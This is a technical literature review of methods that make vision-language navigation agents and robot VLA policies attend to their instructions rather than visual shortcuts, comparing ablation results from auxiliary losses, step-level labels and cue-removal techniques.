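In *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2019) added four losses to a stronger agent. The losses trained this agent, AuxRN, to reconstruct the instruction from its visual history, estimate the share of steps completed, detect when another example's instruction had replaced its own, and predict the angle of its next turn. These success rates come from the ablation.

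| Added training | Familiar buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 46.4% |
| Instruction reconstruction | 60.9% | 49.3% |
| Progress | 60.4% | 48.6% |
| Instruction matching | 56.5% | 48.0% |
| Turning angle | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| All four | 62.9% | 50.6% |
| Synthetic instructions | 64.0% | 50.3% |
| Synthetic instructions and all four | 70.2% | 54.8% |

The angle loss is a useful comparison because its target contains no language and largely duplicates the demonstrated action, yet it raised success in unseen buildings by 1.5 points. Reconstruction raised success by only 1.4 points more than the angle loss did, and progress estimation by only 0.6 more, so much of their benefit may come from having an extra training signal of any kind.

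Better reconstruction didn't improve navigation either. One variant predicted 38.5% of the words correctly in unseen buildings, compared with 26.0% for the standard version, but its SPL was slightly lower, at 44.5 against 45.2. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the reconstruction task. Yet its word accuracy was higher in unseen buildings than in familiar ones (34.9%), which is unusual for overfitting. Another possibility is that the missing words leaked into the reconstruction, because the variant appears to guide it with features from an encoder that has already read the whole instruction.

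### How far counting steps can go

An agent may be able to estimate its progress without reading the instruction. R2R paths have five to seven viewpoints, or four to six moves. An estimator that always assumed five moves, guessing 0.2 after one move and 0.4 after two, would be off by only about 0.07 on average if the three lengths were equally common. AuxRN's mean error was 0.13 in familiar buildings and 0.16 in unseen ones. These errors aren't strictly comparable with the 0.07, because an agent's own paths are less regular than the recorded ones. Still, a low error in estimating progress is no evidence that the agent matched its surroundings to the instruction.

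Distance to the goal is harder to predict by counting steps, because it grows again when the agent strays. When Zhu and colleagues added the distance-based monitor of Ma and colleagues to their agent, the monitor's error in unseen buildings was 0.80, and the agent's success rate there was 46.6%, almost the same as without the monitor (46.4%). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to noisy distance labels. But the error could also be lower with the share of steps completed because that label is easier to predict by counting steps.

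The same problem affects the attention plots in *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent*, which average over many routes and show attention moving steadily from the first words to the last. An agent that shifted its attention forward by a few words at every step, whatever it saw, would produce the same pattern. Neither study's main experiments include an estimator given only the step number. Another check would be to add a sentence to the end of the instruction while keeping the route fixed. An estimator that used the words should then give a lower progress estimate, while the estimate from a step counter would stay the same.

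Newer methods make counting steps less useful, for different reasons. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) has vision-language models judge progress from one observation and a demonstration of the task, so there are no steps to count. The models it tests answer questions rather than act as agents. For navigation, *Progress-Think* (2025) replaces the single completion number with a description of progress in the instruction's terms. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) uses no progress labels. It records where the agent has seen the landmarks mentioned in the instruction, and trains the progress estimator through the navigation decisions that depend on it. Counting steps then helps only if it leads to correct decisions, which it still could on routes as uniform as those in R2R.

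### A follower and a speaker that check each other

Cycle consistency trains the follower and speaker together. In the path cycle, the speaker describes a path A and the follower tries to recover A from the description. In the instruction cycle, the follower carries out an instruction X and the speaker tries to recover X from the resulting path. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Cycle-Consistent Learning for Instruction Following and Generation in Vision-Language Navigation*, write the two losses as

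Δ(A) = −log Σ p(X̂ | A) · p(A | X̂), summed over instructions X̂

Δ(X) = −log Σ p(Â | X) · p(X | Â), summed over paths Â

There are too many possible instructions and paths to sum over, so training uses samples. In the path cycle, the speaker samples a description X̂ of a path A, and the follower learns to imitate A from X̂. The speaker's reward is log p(A | X̂) minus a baseline. The instruction cycle reverses the roles, so the follower's reward is the log-probability of reconstructing its instruction, which is the same quantity as in the bound. The path cycle needs no human instructions, so it can use unlabelled paths.

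A third network, the creator, alters the scenes by blending in image features from another building. It learns to change each scene as much as it can while a discriminator still classifies the scene as a match for the instruction and path. The follower then has to carry out the same instruction among different furniture, which weakens the link between incidental objects and the correct action.

With these methods, the Speaker-Follower agent's success rose from 51.7% to 68.4% in familiar buildings and from 29.9% to 43.5% in unseen ones. The agent had already reached 68.2% and 38.8% with the adversarial paths of Fu and colleagues, so the advantage over earlier synthetic data appeared only in unseen buildings. For the agent from *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching*, success rose from 63.2% with adversarial paths to 68.0% in familiar buildings, and from 47.7% to 50.4% in unseen ones. These agents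 are now obsolete, but the ablation still helps separate the effects of the cycles from those of the altered scenes.

| Training of the Speaker-Follower agent | Success in unseen buildings |
|---|---|
| Follower and speaker trained separately | 29.9% |
| Instruction cycle | 28.6% |
| Path cycle | 33.2% |
| Both cycles | 35.1% |
| Both cycles, with 17,000 unlabelled paths | 37.7% |
| Altered scenes without cycles | 41.7% |
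| All of the above | 43.5% |

The instruction cycle alone, the closest test here of reconstruction as a reward, did not improve navigation. The path cycle did, perhaps because it gave the follower new descriptions of known routes. Altered scenes produced most of the total gain, and adding the cycles raised it by less than two points. Wang, Liang and colleagues also tried masking random parts of the scene instead of blending in another building, but their reported masking results match the baseline on all ten measures. This looks like a copying error, so it's unclear whether the blending was necessary.

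A follower and speaker could satisfy the path cycle with a private code. For example, the speaker could write "sofa" for every left turn, and the follower could learn to turn left at that word regardless of its English meaning. The experiments are good evidence against a complete code like this, because the agents got better at following instructions written by people. The speaker's output also moved closer to human descriptions of the same paths, and 25 students preferred it to the output of two older speakers 68.6% of the time. The students judged how meaningful the instructions were but didn't follow them, so a few words could still have drifted in meaning.

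*FOAM* (Dou and Peng, 2022) reduces this risk by updating the speaker according to how well the follower performs on labelled data after learning from the speaker's instructions. A code that only the two models shared would not improve that performance.

### Reconstruction and subtask prediction since 2025

Some recent VLAs represent movement as a sequence of discrete codes, which a tokeniser produces from recorded motion. Tokenisers usually learn to reproduce the motion as accurately as possible, but motions that differ only slightly in their numerical values can correspond to different verbs. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a frozen vision-language model can recover the instruction from the codes. Policies using this tokeniser succeeded in 71.9% of SimplerEnv episodes, compared with 42.7% for policies using a similar tokeniser without the language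 requirement.

Li and colleagues also address the scene objection more directly than the navigation studies do. In recordings from real robots, they found that movements carry information about the verb beyond what the visible change in the scene provides. That makes reconstruction from actions a meaningful task, but the higher success rate does not itself measure instruction sensitivity, because codes that separate one kind of movement from another may also make the arm more skilful.

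*VLAFlow* (2026) tests whether the content of the predicted text matters. Its control trained a VLA to generate text from other examples in the same batch, while the images, instructions, actions and loss weights stayed the same. It concluded that an arbitrary text-generation task can't replace text that matches the action. However, the shuffling separates the text from its image as well as its action, so either link could explain the benefit. Swapping text only between examples from the same scene would isolate the link to the action. This matters because a policy can appear to understand language when it is relying on the image. In a test of 100 direction commands, *LA4VLA* (2026) found that replacing the paired image with an unaligned observation of the same scene disrupted a policy's response to the instruction.

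Other methods predict a description of the current subtask. *FOCAL-VLA* (2026) trains the language branch of π0.5 to write this description from the image and instruction, but withholds the correct description from the action module. This prevents the module from relying on text it won't have at test time. But the module can still ignore the shared representation, as it can after contrastive training.

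Giving the action module a generated description doesn't guarantee success either. In real-robot tests of *ThinkingVLA* (2026), a version that kept only the subtask text averaged 69.0%, about the same as a version that kept only a predicted image of the future (67.0%). Both matched the full model at hanging up a cup, a single-step task, but fell 25 to 40 points behind it on longer tasks. In navigation, *Aux-Think* (2025) found that mistakes in an agent's written reasoning can accumulate and lead it off course. It therefore trains the agent to produce reasoning but has it act without writing any at test time.

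## Does labelling each step and word help?

Even when an agent learns to estimate its progress, training still pairs the whole instruction with the whole path, without marking which words apply at each moment. In 2020 and 2021, navigation researchers added these labels by hand or with simple rules, and vision-language models now produce them on a much larger scale. Training on labelled steps has often raised success rates, especially on long routes, but few experiments show whether agents use the meaning of the words in each step or only the steps' order and length.

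### A four-step route

Suppose the instruction is "Leave the bedroom. Walk along the hallway past the piano. Turn right into the kitchen. Wait by the fridge." The demonstrator follows it in six actions.

| Actions | One label for the route | Labels with step boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: forward, forward | All four sentences | "Leave the bedroom." |
| 3–4: forward, forward | All four sentences | "Walk along the hallway past the piano." |
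| 5: right | All four sentences | "Turn right into the kitchen." |
| 6: stop | All four sentences | "Wait by the fridge." |

The first four actions are the same, so an agent can get them right by reading about the bedroom, by reading about the piano, or by heading for open floor. There are C(5, 3) = 10 ways to divide six actions among four steps if the steps keep their order and each covers at least one action. The imitation loss doesn't favour any of these divisions, but labelling the step boundaries rules out all but one.

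But step labels, like whole instructions, are redundant if the agent can infer them from the scene. For example, if a robot always picks up the mug before the pudding, it can tell from the scene which step it is on without using the label.

Splitting the route into separate training examples can help more than labelling. After the second action, the agent must stop if its instruction was only "Leave the bedroom", but keep walking if it was the full route description. If both examples are equally common, the instruction provides one bit of information about the action at that point.

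### Reading one sub-instruction at a time

Hong, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation*, used grammatical rules to split the R2R instructions into sub-instructions, then had crowdworkers mark the viewpoints that belong to each one. The resulting dataset, Fine-Grained R2R, averages 3.6 sub-instructions per instruction, each with about seven words.

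Their agent attends to the words of one sub-instruction at a time. A shifting module estimates pₜ, the probability that the next action will complete the current part, and moves on to the next part when pₜ passes a threshold. The loss trains both the actions and the shifts:

L = −Σ log π(aₜ*) − Σ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

Here aₜ* is the correct action, and yₜ is 1 if the agent is within 0.5 metres of the end of the current part and 0 otherwise. Hong and colleagues added the module to four agents, all now obsolete, and tested them in unseen buildings.

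| Agent | Success, without and with sub-instructions | nDTW, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 21.8%, 22.9% | 0.57, 0.58 |
| Speaker-Follower | 29.8%, 34.7% | 0.54, 0.59 |
| Self-Monitoring | 40.7%, 42.4% | 0.58, 0.61 |
| EnvDrop | 46.6%, 46.7% | 0.70, 0.69 |

Each success rate has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so only the Speaker-Follower gain is clearly larger than noise.

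The shifting module worked poorly. With EnvDrop, the best of the four, it detected only 1,256 of 6,021 shifts. It signalled 1,559 shifts over 2,349 instructions, fewer than one each, although a typical instruction needs two or three. If these counts come from ordinary test runs, the agent usually got no further than its first or second sub-instruction, yet it reached the goal in 46.7% of episodes. That would suggest it finished many routes without reading the words that described their endings.

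### Short segments and longer routes

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *BabyWalk*, used segments to help agents follow routes longer than those in training. Their method needs no human labels:

1. Rules split each instruction at punctuation and landmark phrases.
2. A classifier looks for the named landmarks along the path, and dynamic programming chooses the boundaries that best match landmarks to phrases.
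3. The agent learns to imitate one segment at a time, with a summary of what the demonstrator did before.
4. Reinforcement learning then has it complete the last segment alone, then the last two, and so on up to four, with a reward for keeping to the path.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues trained the agent on R4R, which joins two R2R routes, and tested it on R6R and R8R, which join three and four. Instructions average 58 words in R4R and 122 in R8R. The table gives success rates and SDTW, which equals nDTW when an episode succeeds and 0 when it fails. RCM is the agent from *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching*, here with a reward for path fidelity, and FAST is an agent that can backtrack.

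| Agent | R4R | R6R | R8R |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCM | 24.7%, 13.7 | 20.5%, 7.9 | 20.9%, 6.1 |
| FAST | 36.2%, 15.5 | 22.1%, 7.7 | 27.7%, 6.3 |
| BabyWalk | 29.6%, 18.1 | 26.4%, 13.1 | 26.3%, 11.5 |

On R8R, BabyWalk reached the goal slightly less often than FAST but had a much higher SDTW, so it kept closer to the described route when it succeeded. In the ablation, average SDTW on datasets other than R4R was 10.2 after imitation alone, 14.1 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 17.5 with the curriculum. Without memory of earlier segments, the average fell to 9.6. All these versions used the same segments, so the ablation is evidence that the curriculum and the memory help, but it can't show whether the segment boundaries had to be in the right places.

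How an instruction is segmented also depends on the rules used. BabyWalk divides an average R2R instruction into 1.8 segments, half as many as Fine-Grained R2R does. Zhu, Hu and colleagues suspect that the segments were noisier in R4R because their algorithm didn't know where one original route ended and the next began.

### Landmarks as endpoints

He, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Landmark-RxR*, preferred human labels. Thirty annotators spent about 2,700 hours dividing the English instructions of Room-Across-Room (RxR), a larger navigation dataset, at landmarks. Each piece, such as "go toward the door", had to have a clear endpoint and be too small to divide further. The average piece has 21 words and covers 1.6 moves. The researchers also joined neighbouring pieces to make examples of intermediate length. After imitation learning, the results in unseen buildings were:

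| Training examples | Success | nDTW |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces only | 18.6% | 21.8 |
| Complete routes only | 20.7% | 24.3 |
| Joined pieces only | 24.2% | 24.6 |
| Pieces and complete routes | 26.2% | 25.1 |
| All three | 28.4% | 26.7 |

The benefit came from mixing lengths, as one would expect if the agent had to learn from the instruction when to stop. The agent may instead have benefited from more varied starting points and distances. Cutting the routes at random places would help distinguish these explanations, but the main experiments don't include that control.

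The pieces also helped on a different dataset, R2R. An agent trained on R2R alone succeeded in 33.0% of episodes in unseen buildings. Adding complete RxR routes to the training data barely changed this rate (33.1%), while adding the pieces raised it to 40.1%. He, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to finer alignment, but instruction length may also contribute, because R2R instructions are much closer in length to the pieces than to complete RxR instructions.

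The reward can also use landmarks. One version multiplied the agent's distance from selected landmarks by ten when computing nDTW. It scored 33.7% success and 41.0 nDTW, almost the same as an ordinary reward for success and path fidelity (33.6% and 41.0). Another version gave +1 for passing within 3 metres of each selected landmark and −1 for missing it. This raised success to 34.9% but lowered nDTW to 36.6.

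### Timing each word

*Room-Across-Room* (RxR; Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) has even finer labels. People described routes aloud as they moved through the simulator. The software recorded where they looked, and speech recognition matched each word to a time. This "pose trace" shows which words the speaker had said and which parts of the panorama they had seen by each point.

To use the traces, Ku and colleagues added a loss on the agent's attention weights αᵢ over 36 viewing directions:

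L = −log Σ mᵢ αᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if the speaker looked in direction i and 0 otherwise. If half the attention falls on directions the speaker saw, the loss is 0.69, and it reaches zero when all of it does. Averaged over English, Hindi and Telugu, success in unseen buildings changed from 22.8% to 22.6%, and nDTW rose from 38.9 to 39.4. The same method applied to the words did not improve performance. One reason may be that the text label included every word spoken so far, so by the end of the route it excluded almost nothing. Ku and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, and their small recurrent agent is far weaker than current ones.

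Other papers used the traces to label objects. *Less is More* (2021) extracted 971,000 landmark phrases from RxR and matched them to frames. *Grounded Entity-Landmark Adaptive Pre-training for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) described such matches as too imprecise and introduced a dataset with more exact annotations. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) instead generated new instructions together with their alignments.

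### Automatic labels in navigation

In *From Routes to Steps*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically align instruction steps with the path in R2R-CE, a version of R2R in which the agent turns and moves in small increments. A language model rewrites the instruction as a list of steps. A program then divides the path into a stretch for each step, choosing the boundaries that give the lowest total penalty. The penalty rises when the images don't fit the text, when the movement contradicts words such as "left", when a stretch is implausibly short, or when a step about stairs is matched to a stretch where the height doesn't change.

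Route2Step uses these labels to train one model to name the active step and another to carry it out. The second model then tries each step, and the label stays fixed until the model reaches the end of that step, even if it strays. These attempts teach the first model which step is active when the agent is off course. When every attempt at a step fails, an expert demonstrates how to recover.

| Added training | Success in unseen buildings |
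|---|---|
| None | 48.1% |
| 190,000 step labels from the agent's attempts | 50.6% |
| 11,500 recovery actions | 49.4% |
| 200,000 ordinary corrective actions | 49.8% |
| Step labels and ordinary corrective actions | 54.4% |
| Step labels and recovery actions | 55.3% |

The baseline already uses the aligned steps, so these gains come from learning to handle mistakes rather than from adding step boundaries to ordinary demonstrations. Step labels raised success by about 5 to 6 points when the agent also had corrective actions, but by only 2.5 points on their own.

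The first model's predicted step matched the human label in Fine-Grained R2R 58.6% of the time on the demonstrated path and 54.1% after detours or loops. The mismatches include alignment errors, the model's own mistakes, and differences in how people and programs divide instructions. On RxR, where the training labels came from Landmark-RxR, accuracy on the demonstrated path was 70.0%. Better labels may explain part of the gap, but the instructions also differ.

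A single 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data named the step slightly more accurately, at 60.7% on the path and 55.6% off it. But it reached the goal in 50.7% of episodes, compared with 55.3% for Route2Step's two 3-billion-parameter models. The larger model predicted actions without first writing the step, so it could represent the right step and still make little use of it. Contrastive training has a similar problem, since the action head may not use good representations.

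*GuidedNav* (2026) uses labels to train the model's attention just before the first action. It adds the loss −c log Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ is the attention on word i, the sum covers the words of the active step, and c keeps long steps from dominating. If attention on those words rises from 25% to 50%, the loss falls from 1.39c to 0.69c. A similar loss directs visual attention to the landmark. The agent doesn't need the step or landmark labels at test time. However, attending to a word doesn't guarantee that the word changes the action.

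GuidedNav succeeded in 65.4% of episodes on R2R-CE and 64.9% on RxR-CE, compared with 60.5% and 57.4% for the best earlier camera-only agents in its comparison. GuidedNav differs from those agents in many ways, and it also learns from geometric features unrelated to language. On shorter routes, it succeeded about as often as a version of the same model without the added guidance, and on longer routes it succeeded more often.

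### Automatic labels for robot arms

Robot researchers now apply step labels to whole pretraining collections. *PDRVLA* (2026) covers about 1.88 million episodes, reusing existing labels where it can and generating the rest with the vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B. Small errors add up across the steps of a task. If a program places each boundary between steps correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three boundaries in a four-step task right only 73% of the time.

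Several methods try to limit these errors:

- *From Foundation to Application* (2026) allows a new boundary only when the object or type of action changes, or after a sustained pause.
- *InSight* (2026) gives the labelling model a description of the arm's motion in each frame to check against the image. CAST went further by computing its atomic commands from movement alone.
- *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) cuts LIBERO demonstrations where the gripper grasps or releases something, then has a model classify each segment several times and takes a majority vote.

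If each vote were independent and right 80% of the time, three votes would raise accuracy to about 90%. Votes from one model looking at the same frames probably share many mistakes, so the real gain will be smaller.

*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the robot policy Octo on automatically segmented data improved performance, especially on longer and unseen tasks. The data were also augmented, so it is harder to attribute the improvement to segmentation alone.

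Some policies also need the task split into steps when they run. *SeqVLA* (2025) trains on one prompt per subtask, such as "Pick up the spinach", and on manual labels that mark when each subtask is complete. A person or another model must turn "pack the salad" into such prompts, and a false completion signal could start the next subtask too early.

### Learning the order instead of the words

An agent can also learn when steps usually end. Hong and colleagues give their shifting module the number of sub-instructions left. They describe this as giving the module a prior on when to shift, before it sees the scene. As with progress estimates, an agent could often be right just by counting moves.

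Route2Step provides indirect evidence of this shortcut. Before training on the agent's own attempts, its step tracker's accuracy fell from 58.9% on the demonstrated path to 43.5% after detours, backtracking and loops. These add movement without progress, so they would mislead a tracker that mostly counts frames. After that training, the drop was less than five points. But unfamiliar views could also have caused the larger drop.

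A direct test would swap two steps, or replace one with a feasible alternative, and check whether the agent changes its route accordingly. The main experiments with Fine-Grained R2R, BabyWalk, Landmark-RxR and Route2Step don't include such a test. CITL used instructions with shuffled parts as negative examples in training, which doesn't test the agent's actions either.

Huang, Wang and colleagues added the predicted step to the input of four existing agents without retraining them. Success rose from 42.5% to 47.4% for the weakest agent, NaVid, and from 56.8% to 57.4% for the strongest, StreamVLN. Naming the active step can therefore help an agent that already has the full instruction. Adding a wrong step from the same instruction would show how much the gain depends on choosing the right step.

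## What happens when the visual shortcut is masked or removed?

Most of the methods described so far add instructions, labels or losses and leave the images unchanged. Researchers have also changed what the agent sees, so that the scene no longer reveals the task. Navigation researchers who tried this around 2020 raised success rates in unseen buildings by a few percentage points. More recent experiments with robot arms have nearly eliminated the scene shortcut in small, controlled tests, but some policies got worse at their ordinary tasks.

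### Why removing information can help or harm

Let r(v) be what remains of the observation v after the change. Since r(v) holds no information about the task or the action that v lacked,

H(ℓ | r(v)) ≥ H(ℓ | v)

H(a | r(v), ℓ) ≥ H(a | v, ℓ)

Removing visual information can make the instruction more informative about the correct action, as intended, but it can also make that action harder to predict even when the agent reads the instruction.

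Suppose a robot learns two equally common tasks, one recorded only by the left camera and the other only by the right. The camera angle reveals the task, so H(ℓ | v), the entropy of the instruction given the image, is zero. Removing every trace of the angle raises this entropy to one bit if nothing else in the image reveals the task. But the policy also needs the angle to locate objects relative to the arm, so without it the arm may reach for the correct bowl and miss.

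### Appearance features in navigation

In *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020) investigated why R2R agents do worse in unseen buildings. Agents did better in familiar buildings even when the instructions for both were equally similar to those in training, so unfamiliar wording didn't explain the gap. An agent whose image features were all zeros succeeded in 38.5% of episodes in familiar buildings and 41.0% in unseen ones, so the layout of the routes didn't explain it either. With images, success rose by 17.6 points to 56.1% in familiar buildings, but by only 6.5 points to 47.5% in unseen ones.

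The agent's image features were 2,048 numbers per view from ResNet, an image-recognition network. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these numbers captured textures and styles peculiar to each house, and replaced them with coarser descriptions. One used ResNet's probabilities for 1,000 object classes. Others used the area of the view covered by each detected object or by each of 42 categories. The category areas came either from the dataset's labels or from a small network that predicted them from the ResNet features. The table gives success rates in familiar and unseen buildings.

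| Image description | R2R | R4R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet features | 56.1%, 47.5% | 54.6%, 30.7% |
| Object-class probabilities | 47.1%, 48.2% | 28.7%, 28.9% |
| Areas of detected objects | 55.9%, 50.0% | 48.8%, 32.0% |
| Category areas, from labels | 55.6%, 56.2% | 47.6%, 35.9% |
| Category areas, predicted | 52.6%, 53.3% | 38.0%, 34.3% |

A smaller gap between success in familiar and unseen buildings isn't always an improvement. On R4R, class probabilities cut the gap from 23.9 points to 0.2, but only because success fell by almost half in familiar buildings and slightly in unseen ones. The predicted category areas are more convincing, since they raised success in unseen buildings on both datasets. The small network computes these areas from the ResNet features, so they can't add information about the image. Discarding detail probably helped, although the extra labels used to train the small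 network may have helped too. These experiments measure success in unseen buildings, not whether the agent responded more to a changed instruction.

*Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, by Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), instead removes features at random. Its method, environmental dropout, gave the EnvDrop agent its name. Ordinary dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero, with a new choice for every view. If a chair appears in three neighbouring views and dropout removes half of the features, a feature that represents the chair disappears from all three only one time in eight. Environmental dropout applies one mask ξ to the image features f of every view along the route:

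f′ = f ⊙ ξ

The symbol ⊙ means element-wise multiplication. Each element of ξ is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise, which keeps the average size of the features the same. The mask now either removes the feature for the chair from every view or keeps it in all of them, as though the agent were in a different house. It does not change the direction of each view.

Tan and colleagues combined environmental dropout with instructions from a speaker model. In unseen buildings, the agent's success rate was 48.2% with those instructions alone and 48.4% with ordinary dropout added. With environmental dropout, it was 49.0% when the speaker and the agent had different masks and 52.2% when they shared one, which makes the speaker less likely to mention something the agent can't see. Success in familiar buildings also rose, from 58.1% to 62.1%. The gap between familiar and unseen buildings therefore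 stayed at 9.9 points, so the agent improved overall without becoming less dependent on familiar surroundings.

Random masking is also a poor way to remove a particular cue. If ten features each reveal the camera angle and the mask drops each feature independently with probability one half, only one mask in 1,024 will drop all ten on average. With any other mask, the agent can still identify the task from the angle.

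### Making the cue unreliable during training

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) target the cue directly. They trained several VLAs on two LIBERO Spatial tasks, each recorded from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. The shortcut rate is the share of swapped episodes in which the arm attempts the task paired with that viewpoint in training.

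The policies differed greatly in how often they took the shortcut, even though they trained on the same demonstrations. SmolVLA, a small VLA, never took it, but often did after Gerigk and colleagues replaced its vision-language model with π0's. The structure of the data, which Xing and colleagues had emphasised, is therefore only part of the explanation.

To see where the cue enters, Gerigk and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of the next action, h, with two reference points. One, c_task, is the average representation for the instructed task in its usual view. The other, c_cue, is the average for the task that usually goes with the current view. The "action margin" is

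m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The measure is −1 if h coincides with the reference for the instructed task and 1 if it coincides with the reference for the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, the measure correlated strongly with the shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83).

They then used attention knockout, which stops the action representation from drawing on one source, such as the image or the instruction, at a chosen layer. Blocking the image in early layers consistently lowered the margin, which means the image had been shifting the action towards the cue. In later layers, the instruction could shift the action back towards the right task. This correction was strong in SmolVLA but weak or even reversed in models prone to the shortcut.

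Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the average of the visual features. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. The classifier learns to lower L_task, but its gradient changes sign before it reaches the visual part of the policy, which therefore learns to raise L_task. The visual features keep shifting to confuse the classifier, and the instruction becomes the steadier guide to the task.

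Gerigk and colleagues also tested this in another simulator, RoboTwin. The arm had to put a cube on a mat to the left or right, and the background colour predicted the side. Each cell gives the average over three training runs, without and with scrubbing.

| Test and policy | Success, swapped cue | Shortcut rate | Success, usual cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, SmolVLA | 10%, 73% | 0%, 0% | 62%, 74% |
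| LIBERO, MiniVLA | 0%, 26% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 44% |
| LIBERO, π0 | 0%, 48% | 99%, 0% | 70%, 69% |
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 28% | 66%, 45% |
| RoboTwin, SmolVLA | 5%, 86% | 0%, 0% | 98%, 95% |
| RoboTwin, π0 | 0%, 62% | 100%, 0% | 94%, 85% |
| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 0%, 39% | 100%, 39% | 97%, 57% |

This is strong evidence that π0 became more sensitive to instructions, especially in RoboTwin. Both mats there are always in view, so when the background is misleading, only the instruction identifies the right one. SmolVLA's improvement must have another explanation, because its shortcut rate was already zero. Scrubbing may have made it more robust to unfamiliar combinations, or it may have benefited from the small trainable adapter that scrubbing adds to its normally frozen visual encoder.

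The π0.5 averages combine runs with very different results. On LIBERO, scrubbing worked in two runs, but the third still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. Success with the usual cue also fell by 21 points on LIBERO and 40 on RoboTwin. Gerigk and colleagues chose w separately for each model and test, partly based on success with swapped cues, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

In a test on a real two-armed robot, the colour of a cup and a towel in the background both predicted where the cup should go. Without scrubbing, a version of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model followed the misleading cues in all 40 trials where they were swapped; with scrubbing, it succeeded in all 40. Each result comes from a single training run. This test and the simulations each involve only two tasks, so it is unclear whether scrubbing would work with dozens.

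After scrubbing, the cue was still present in the visual features, since a classifier trained afterwards could identify the task from them, so the policy had learned to rely on them less. Simply discouraging the model from attending to the image was less effective. This was tested using "language share", which compares how far the action representation moves when the instruction changes with how far it moves when the cue changes. Language share rose to over 90% in every model tested, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped episodes and π0.5 in 79%.

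### Predicting a future without the camera angle

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, specify in advance which visual changes the policy should ignore. They choose four families: viewpoint, the appearance of the surroundings, the properties of the camera, and image damage such as blur. Their method, DILL, has two stages:

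1. Two video encoders learn from altered recordings. The task encoder learns to give similar vectors to the same clip under different alterations, such as a view from the left and a view from the right. The domain encoder learns to give similar vectors to different clips under the same alteration. Another loss discourages correlation between the two sets of vectors.
2. The policy learns to predict the task vector of the next stretch of video. It also forms a representation of the current scene, which a further loss discourages from correlating with the domain vector. The action head receives both.

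Kim and colleagues tested DILL with a LIBERO diagnostic from Xing and colleagues. During training, the policy sees five tasks only from the left and five only from the right, and the test swaps the sides. "Shortcut degree" is how often the policy does a task associated with the current view instead of the task it was instructed to do. It runs from 0 to 1 and is shown as a percentage in the table.

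| Training | Success, usual views | Success, swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Imitation with altered recordings | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Prediction of ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without the loss on the current scene | 60% | 44% | 6% |
| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The shortcut nearly disappeared only when training used the separated task and domain vectors. Training on altered recordings was not enough, nor was predicting the future from ordinary video features. Future prediction wasn't necessary to remove the shortcut, since the version without it did slightly better on swapped views, but it raised success on the usual views from 50% to 66%. Imitation with the same altered recordings scored 16 points higher on the usual views, a substantial advantage if the robot will mostly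 work in familiar conditions.

The diagnostic can't show whether DILL uses its instructions if the scenes contain only one bowl, as in the simulations of Xing and colleagues. A more informative real-robot test swapped the pairings used in training, where red targets always appeared with the left camera and blue targets with the right. DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% of trials, compared with 29.7% for ordinary imitation, and its shortcut degree fell from 47.2% to zero. A version that matched the current task vector instead of a future one did about as well, at 83.3%.

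But instruction use can still be fragile. On LIBERO-Plus, which disturbs LIBERO's scenes and instructions in controlled ways, DILL averaged 69.1% across four kinds of visual disturbance, compared with 38.2% for imitation with altered recordings. When LIBERO-Plus changed the language of the instructions, DILL's success fell to 2.9%, while the lowest-scoring of the five other VLAs compared reached 23.0%. A policy that treated each training instruction as a fixed label would fail in this way. Kim and colleagues don't report the imitation control's results on the language test, so it isn't clear whether DILL caused the weakness.

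### Hiding every object the instruction doesn't need

Both of these methods change how the policy represents the scene. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, edit the images before the policy receives them. Their system, OBEYED-VLA, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and lists the objects it involves, such as the ketchup and the bin.
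2. Another network outlines each object in the main camera's view and numbers it. The vision-language model picks the numbers that match its list.
3. The vision-language model finds the same objects in the wrist camera's view, using cut-outs from the main view for comparison.
4. The system hides everything else and replaces the remaining pixels with estimated depth, which preserves shape but not colour or texture.

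Vo and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 2,000 real demonstrations, each with a single object beside a bin, and then tested it with several objects on the table.

| Images given to π0 | Four distractors | "Left", "middle" or "right" object | Four distractors, all objects new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Filtered, in colour | 83% | 70% | 70% |
| Filtered, as depth | 85% | 73% | 78% |

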